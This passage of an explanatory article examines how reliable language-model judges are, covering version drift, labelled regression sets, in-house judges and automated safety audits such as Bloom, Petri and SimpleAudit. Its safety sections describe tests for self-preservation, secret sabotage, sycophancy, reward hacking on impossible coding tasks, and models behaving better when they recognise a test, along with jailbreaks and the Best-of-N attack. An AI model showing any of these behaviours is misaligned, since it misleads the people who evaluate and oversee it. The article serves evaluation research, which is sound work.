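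Developers can't assume that a newer judge will be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though its comments were still specific and its lists of defects still distinguished good proposals from bad. Developers who checked only its average score would have missed this, but 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed.

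Rewording the prompt partly restored Mistral's range of scores, which suggests that a prompt written for one version may not suit the next. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) measured how a prompt's effect differs between older and newer models. Ten models checked 2,700 texts against their sources, first with a plain prompt and then with a longer one that warned against overconfidence and told them to argue both sides before deciding. On average, the longer prompt lowered balanced accuracy by 1.8 points for the five older models and raised it by 0.7 points for the five newer ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 81.7% to 79.3%, and GPT-5.4 rose from 81.3% to 81.9%.

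These differences are small, and they measure the effect of a prompt rather than how much a bot's pass rate would change after an upgrade. But a developer who tested the longer prompt on GPT-4.1 and rejected it would have reason to try it again on GPT-5.4. The longer prompt also made the judges' reported confidence more accurate for all ten models.

Vendors can also remove a feature that a grading method needs. Some methods calculate a score from log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. According to Hsiao, Google withdrew log-probabilities from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI cut the number of alternatives it reports from 20 to 5.

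A panel with judges from three vendors can keep working if one vendor withdraws a model, but its scores can shift whenever any of the three makes a change. MagicSchool considered mixed panels and decided they were too complicated to manage for the small gain it could measure.

### Re-running a fixed labelled set

A team can detect a change in its judge by having it regrade replies whose correct grades people have already settled. For the shop, the procedure could be:

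1. Staff label about 100 of the bot's replies, including plenty of wrong ones. The developer stores each reply with its question, the policy text and the judge prompt, and doesn't use the set for tuning.
2. The current judge grades the whole set twice, to show how much its verdicts vary when nothing has changed.
3. The test program repeats the grading on a schedule and whenever the vendor announces a new version.
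4. If more verdicts change than in step 2, the developer measures the judge's sensitivity and specificity again and has it regrade last week's replies.

Suppose the new version changes its verdict on 10 of the 100 replies, nine from pass to fail and one from fail to pass. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time, so the judge has probably become stricter. The labels then show whether the nine replies should have failed.

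*LLM Judges as Raters* found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of its five version changes, while detecting the smallest took about 100. Pass/fail verdicts contain less information than scores out of 1,000, so the shop may need more.

For judges that give scores, Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls. The team should not use the new judge if it gives the same score more than half the time or barely separates good items from bad. If the old and new judges' rankings of the items differ more than rankings from two runs of the same version would, the team should rescore the old items with the new judge or keep the old one. If only the general level of the scores has moved, converting old scores to new ones may be enough.

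Even that conversion leaves errors in individual verdicts. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, their scores fell on different sides of the acceptance threshold for 12.5% of the 48 test proposals, but for 33% of a larger set. Converting the scores reduced disagreement on the larger set only to 19%. A small labelled set can therefore show that a judge has changed without showing by how much.

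The set can also show whether a falling score comes from the bot or the judge, because a change in the bot can't affect stored replies. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, used this to monitor a continuous stream of scores. The method detected a switch of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product. A team that checks continuously needs a statistical test designed for it. Li found that repeating an ordinary significance test after every new result raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

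### Judges trained and run in-house

A team that runs a downloaded model on its own computers decides when its judge changes and keeps customers' messages in-house. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) developed JudgeLM, an early judge of this kind, partly for these reasons. They trained models with 7 to 33 billion parameters on GPT-4's verdicts on answers to 100,000 questions. The smallest could grade 5,000 pairs of answers in three minutes on eight A100 graphics processors.

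Zhu and colleagues report that JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 over 90% of the time, more often than people agree with one another. But JudgeLM was trained to copy GPT-4's judgments, so it should agree with them, even where they are wrong. Its training data also reflects GPT-4 only as it was when the researchers collected the data. JudgeLM was sensitive to task format. Versions trained without reference answers did poorly when given them, and versions trained with reference answers did poorly without them, until the researchers mixed both kinds of example in training.

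Specialised judges may also generalise poorly. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) cites a finding by Huang and others that JudgeLM and similar models often failed outside the area they were trained on.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how well such judges grade answers from models newer than those used in their training. They trained three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, to pick the correct answer from a pair of answers to a maths problem, using three training methods. The training answers came from older models that solved 17–26% of the problems, and the test answers came from newer models that solved 42–50%.

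All nine judges did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Outdated training was at least part of the cause, because judges trained on the newer answers did better on them in every case, by up to 7.6 points. Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder for any judge to spot. The retrained judges did only slightly worse on the older answers and sometimes did better. For two of the three models, giving an existing judge further training on new answers worked about as well as training one from scratch.

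New questions often lowered the judges' accuracy more than new models did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on problems they had never seen than on new answers to problems from their training. The difference was up to 10.2 points, and the largest judge usually lost the most accuracy. A shop that trained a judge on questions about returns could expect it to do worse when customers start asking about a new repair service.

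An in-house judge therefore needs hardware, someone to maintain it, and new labelled answers whenever the bot's model or its customers' questions change much. MagicSchool considered training its own judges but decided the benefit was too uncertain to justify the investment. The shop could avoid training a judge by giving a small general-purpose model a reference answer, which worked well in Krumdick and colleagues' tests.

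## Automated safety tests, where the judge is hardest to replace

Staff can check the support bot's answers about returns against the shop's policy, but safety researchers often test for behaviour that they can't check against a written policy. Examples are sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and self-preservation (a model acting to avoid being shut down or changed). Either can take many forms over a long conversation, and the same words can be fine in one context but not in another. For instance, praise for a good business plan is accurate, but the same praise is sycophantic if the plan is hopeless.

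Rules written in code catch only part of the behaviour that safety tests look for. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used an existing sycophancy test whose scoring rule looked for apologetic language. They had to add a language-model judge because a model can apologise to a user who objects and still stick to its answer.

The test cases are hard to produce too. Some of these behaviours appear only after several turns, or only when a model can use tools. To test for them by hand, a researcher has to invent a company, write its emails and documents, run the model and read what it did. Anthropic argues that models now have far more possible behaviours than people can test manually. Researchers therefore have models write the scenarios, play the user and grade the transcript. Nobody can write a reference answer in advance, because the models produce the conversation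 during the test.

### Bloom's four stages

Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. The researcher supplies a seed, which is a settings file with a description of the behaviour, optional example transcripts and a choice of models. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. In the understanding stage, a model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of what counts as the behaviour. The later stages reuse this account.
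2. In the ideation stage, a model invents scenarios. Each one sets out the situation, the user, the instructions to the evaluated model and how the behaviour might show itself.
3. In the rollout stage, a model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the evaluated model calls. The conversation ends after a set number of turns, or earlier if this model decides that the behaviour has appeared.
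4. In the judgment stage, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. It also scores secondary qualities such as realism, and a further model then summarises the whole set.

Judgments by models other than the judge therefore also affect the result. All the later stages rely on the first stage's interpretation of the behaviour, and the third stage includes a separate verdict. In one experiment with conversations of up to 25 turns, the model playing the user ended 45% of them early by declaring success too soon.

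Gupta and colleagues published results for 16 models on four behaviours, using Claude Opus 4.1 in every role except that of the evaluated model. The test for self-preferential bias hardly needs a judge. Bloom has a model pick the best of several options, one of which it links to that model, and counts any choice of that option as biased. If the model had to answer with a letter, code could score the test. In a second test, the evaluated model is told to carry out a secret act of sabotage, so the judge at least has a specific act to look for. For self-preservation and for encouraging a user's delusions, the judge has only a description of the behaviour.

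### The elicitation rate

Bloom's headline figure is the elicitation rate:

elicitation rate = transcripts that score 7 or more out of 10 / all transcripts

Because of the threshold, this figure can change with the judge's strictness even when the evaluated model's behavior stays the same. Suppose that out of 100 transcripts, a judge gives 15 a score of 6, 10 a score of 7 and 15 a score of 8 or more. With a threshold of 7, the elicitation rate is 25%. If the vendor updates the judge, the rate for the same transcripts falls to 15% if every score drops by one point and rises to 40% if every score goes up by one.

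The effect depends on how many transcripts lie near the threshold. If a model clearly shows or clearly doesn't show a behaviour in each transcript, strict and lenient judges will give it about the same rate. Bloom also reports the average score, which changes by at most one point when the judge's scores shift by one point.

### What forty labelled transcripts can show

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 models (12 according to the appendix) score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest Spearman rank correlation with the human labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that these two models had an advantage, because the team had refined the prompts by fixing mistakes that the same models made.

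Spearman's correlation is weak evidence that the elicitation rate is accurate, because it only compares the order of scores. A judge that scored every transcript one point too high would have almost the same correlation with people, but in the example above it would raise the rate from 25% to 40%. In a more relevant comparison, the researchers sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), and found that Opus agreed with people most consistently in the low and high groups. In a few cases, either Opus or people gave a low score and the other gave a high one, and the researchers found no systematic cause.

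A sample of 40 is enough to show that Opus's scores are related to people's. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.73 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.86, and 0.54 to 0.87 for the correlation of 0.75. But the sample is too small to show how often the judge errs near the threshold. If a judge put 4 of the 40 transcripts on the wrong side of it, the true error rate could be from 3% to 24%. And with three or four transcripts per behaviour, the check couldn't reveal that a judge was good at spotting sycophancy but poor at spotting self-preservation.

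The researchers also chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which makes them easier to rank correctly than transcripts from a suite where most score 1 or 2. This choice also means the 40 transcripts are not a random sample, which a correction with human labels requires.

Later work has used even smaller checks. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), one person reviewed ten transcripts for each of three judges, without seeing the judges' verdicts. One judge agreed with the person on seven of ten, and the paper attributes the disagreement to the person misreading the rubric. That may be true, but a check can't provide evidence against a judge if researchers side with the judge whenever it disagrees with the person. The paper says that ten transcripts can reveal only a badly miscalibrated judge.

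Gupta and colleagues also had judges score the same transcripts five times. The Claude models, Sonnet 4 in particular, almost never changed a score. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially for self-preservation and for reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. An elicitation rate based on GPT-5's scores would therefore change between runs even if the transcripts were identical.

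### Models altered on purpose

With so few labels, the researchers needed another way to check whether Bloom's scores were meaningful. They made ten altered models by giving Claude Sonnet 4 or 3.7 hidden instructions to behave oddly, for instance by flattering users or defending the moral worth of objects. They then ran Bloom on each altered model and the same model without the instructions, with 50 transcripts per suite and three repetitions. The judge couldn't see the instructions. Nobody had to label a transcript, because the researchers already knew which model should score higher, which is a metamorphic relation applied to a whole test suite.

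Bloom distinguished nine of the ten altered models from their baselines. The exception was the model altered to promote itself, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that its baseline promoted itself about as much.

Nine out of ten is good evidence that Bloom detects large differences, but the test was easy. The researchers used the same description of the behaviour to instruct the altered model and to set up the evaluation, so the altered model was acting out the definition the judge applied. A tendency a model picked up in training would probably match the definition less closely. A judge that was one point too lenient could also pass this test, because it would raise both models' scores.

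Changing the model that plays the user can matter as much as changing the judge. The researchers had four models play the user in the same scenarios, with Opus 4.1 always as the judge. One altered model grew steadily more cheerful during a conversation. It scored only about 1 point above its baseline when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about 6 points when the other three did. A low elicitation rate can therefore mean that the behaviour never had a chance to appear in the conversation.

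### Petri

Anthropic released Petri two months before Bloom. Petri looks for any worrying behaviour, given a short instruction about where to look, whereas Bloom measures one behaviour. Petri's three roles are the auditor, the target (the model being evaluated) and the judge. The auditor invents a user and a set of tools, talks to the target, and can go back and try a different approach if the target resists. The judge then reads the transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, the judge scores up to 38 built-in dimensions from 1 to 10, such as "unprompted sycophancy" and "concerning", and must cite particular messages to justify each score.

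When researchers use Petri for its original purpose, a judge's errors are easier to tolerate. They read the highest-scoring transcripts themselves, so a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. But a failure that the judge misses stays hidden. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports that such audits still require people to read transcripts, and acknowledges that the models that first filtered them may have dropped real cases.

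Researchers also use Petri's scores to compare models, and the judge's errors directly affect those comparisons. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 scenarios on every model. Judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored all 362 transcripts per model, producing 1,086 sets of scores. Using judges from three vendors limits the influence of any one vendor. Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful mainly relative to one another, because their absolute level depends on how many of the scenarios could provoke the behaviour, a largely arbitrary number.

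Version 2.0 also added a model that checks how realistic the auditor is and has it rewrite implausible messages. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so this check helps the scores reflect ordinary use. But it also makes the test depend on one more model's judgement.

Later in 2026, Anthropic released Petri 3.0, which includes Bloom and separates the auditor from the target so that users can modify each one. Anthropic also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral. The documentation for the new Bloom, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, tells users to cite every result with its full seed configuration.

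The transfer means a vendor no longer controls the tool, but the judge is usually still a vendor's model. The example commands in the documentation use Claude models as both auditor and judge. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used GPT-5.5 in both roles, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6. When one model does both jobs, the judge is likely to share any misunderstanding of the behaviour that the auditor built into the conversation.

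Slater and colleagues measured how much Petri's scores depend on the set-up. They tested Grok 4.5 for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. Its average score was 1.7 out of 10 when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor and 4.8 when Grok 4.5 was. When the auditors could see a description of a related benchmark and transcripts from it, the scores rose to 6.1 and 9.1 respectively. These differences may well be real, since the auditors created different conversations, but neither 1.7 nor 9.1 alone is an adequate measure of how often Grok cheats.

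The choice of rubric also affected the conclusions. In a further experiment, giving the auditor real code to work from clearly lowered reward hacking in three of the four pairings of auditor and target. When the same three judges scored the same transcripts with another team's yes/no rubric, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Slater and colleagues think the coarser scale was less sensitive, but they collected no human labels, so they can't tell which rubric was more accurate.

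### Scoring without a labelled benchmark

A public agency in Norway that wants to choose between two models for advising citizens may find no Norwegian safety benchmark at all. In May 2026, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, proposed a way to decide whether scores from an automated audit are good enough for such a comparison when nobody has labelled anything. Their tool, SimpleAudit, also has an auditor, a target and a judge. For each of N scenarios, the judge gives a severity label s from 0 (a critical failure) to 4 (no problem):

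score = 100 / (4N) × the sum of s over all scenarios

The share of scenarios labelled 0, meaning a critical failure, is reported separately because an average can hide these failures. For example, seven perfect results and one critical failure average 87.5 out of 100.

The proposal has three requirements, which the researchers tested on eight Norwegian scenarios with models from the Qwen3.5 family in all three roles:

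| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The score responds to a known difference in safety | Compare each model with a copy that has lost its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests | A run of the original outscored a run of the copy 89–100% of the time |
| The score depends mainly on the evaluated model | Vary the evaluated model, the auditor and the judge | Shares of variation: 0.52 for the evaluated model, 0.28 for the auditor, 0.25 for the judge |
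| The score is stable when the test is repeated | Run every combination ten times | One run was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, and nine runs were 0.9 points from it |

Each share in the second row compares one factor with the variation that none of the three explains, so the shares don't add up to 1. The evaluated model has the largest share partly because half the models were copies that the researchers had made unsafe. An agency would be choosing between ordinary models, and the evaluated model's lead was much narrower when the researchers left out the altered copies. The shares were then 0.86 for the evaluated model, 0.73 for the auditor and 0.69 for the judge.

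The third result is weaker than it looks. The nine runs are a subset of the ten that make up the average, and leaving out one run in ten always moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it. A ninth of 8.3 is 0.9, so this figure follows from the single-run error and adds no evidence that the tool is stable. By the usual square-root rule, the average of ten fresh runs would typically be nearly 3 points from the long-run average. That is small enough to detect the larger differences in the paper, such as a 14-point gap between two 4-billion-parameter models, but not the smallest, which was 0.8 points.

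The requirements can rule out a bad score. Gautam and colleagues applied them to three of Petri's dimensions, and only "concerning" met all three requirements. "Admirable" failed the second because the judge accounted for at least as much of the variation in scores as the evaluated model did. "Unprompted bizarre behaviour" met the second but didn't reliably separate the safe models from the altered copies.

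### Does this reduce dependence on the judge?

Reporting only the differences between models reduces one part of the dependence on the judge. An agency that does this doesn't need to know how strict its judge is, as long as the judge is equally strict with all the models. Gautam and colleagues recommend this approach, and they found that when the better judges disagreed, it was mostly by a single step of severity.

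However, the judge may not be equally strict with all models. In a separate comparison on one set of English scenarios, a Qwen judge gave Qwen models 77–91 points and Gemma models 3–20. The paper interprets this as a real difference in behaviour. It may be, but the study did not control for a judge's preference for models from its own family.

For the rest, the method measures dependence on the judge without reducing it. An agency learns how much its scores would change with a different judge, but not which judge is right. Suppose it replaced the judge with a line of code that marked a reply as safe whenever it contained a refusal. That rule would probably meet all three requirements, since the altered copies refuse less, refusals depend mainly on the evaluated model, and their frequency stabilises over repeated runs. It would also rank a model that refused every question as the safest. *Petri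 Bloom and sycophantic guilt* describes a similar problem with Petri and Bloom, which can detect a particular kind of sycophancy instead of the behaviour the researcher wanted to test.

Gautam and colleagues even relied on a judge to choose the judges for their test. They used GPT-5's verdicts as the standard and found that the smallest Qwen model labelled 44% of the severe failures as minor or as no problem. The two largest local judges did so about 10% of the time, and GPT-5 disagreed with itself in this way 4% of the time. The published results for the first requirement leave out the two weakest judges for this reason, so it isn't clear whether the three requirements alone would have exposed them. The researchers say their method doesn't prove that a score reflects real-world safety. As next steps, they name comparison with human judgment and tests of the requirements on deliberately bad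 scoring tools.

### Judges on harmful and adversarial text

Two studies from March 2026 compared safety judges with people and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 general-purpose models as judges on 534 items, most of them replies that might be harmful, illegal or damaging to a brand. The best judge, GPT-4o, had an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, of 0.96 out of 1. However, one person had labelled all the items, only 34 of them involved jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), and the study didn't test attacks on the judge itself. Nearly every judge did slightly or considerably worse when it reviewed its own verdict.

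*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels on four models' replies to harmful requests, most of them disguised with known attacks. Four specialised safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, were right only slightly more often than chance on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong.

The two studies tested different judges on different material. Biskupski and Kleber also tried specialised safety models, and on average all of them did worse than a small general-purpose one. The items in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were harder, too, because the researchers kept only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. That removed the plain refusals, which any judge would grade correctly. The near-chance accuracy therefore doesn't apply to all replies, but it does apply to those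 that a safety test counts as failures. Going by the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22%. (The text attaches the percentages the wrong way round.)

False alarms like these build up when a test searches for failures. The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand would produce about ten false successes in 10,000 tries. In one comparison, Best-of-N went from the most effective attack to the least effective when the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed. This correction may be too harsh, since an attack with several flagged replies needs only one to be harmful. Bloom's conversations also end when a model classifies the behaviour as present,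 so they may favour transcripts that only look like failures.

Unlike the shop's tests, safety tests may also contain material that a vendor's model refuses to read. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop three OpenAI models after content filters blocked their requests. Slater and colleagues first chose Claude Sonnet 5 as their judge, but it refused so often that they replaced it with three downloadable models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that sending harmful text to commercial services frequently led to account suspensions. A team may therefore need a judge it can run itself, even if a vendor's model would grade more accurately.
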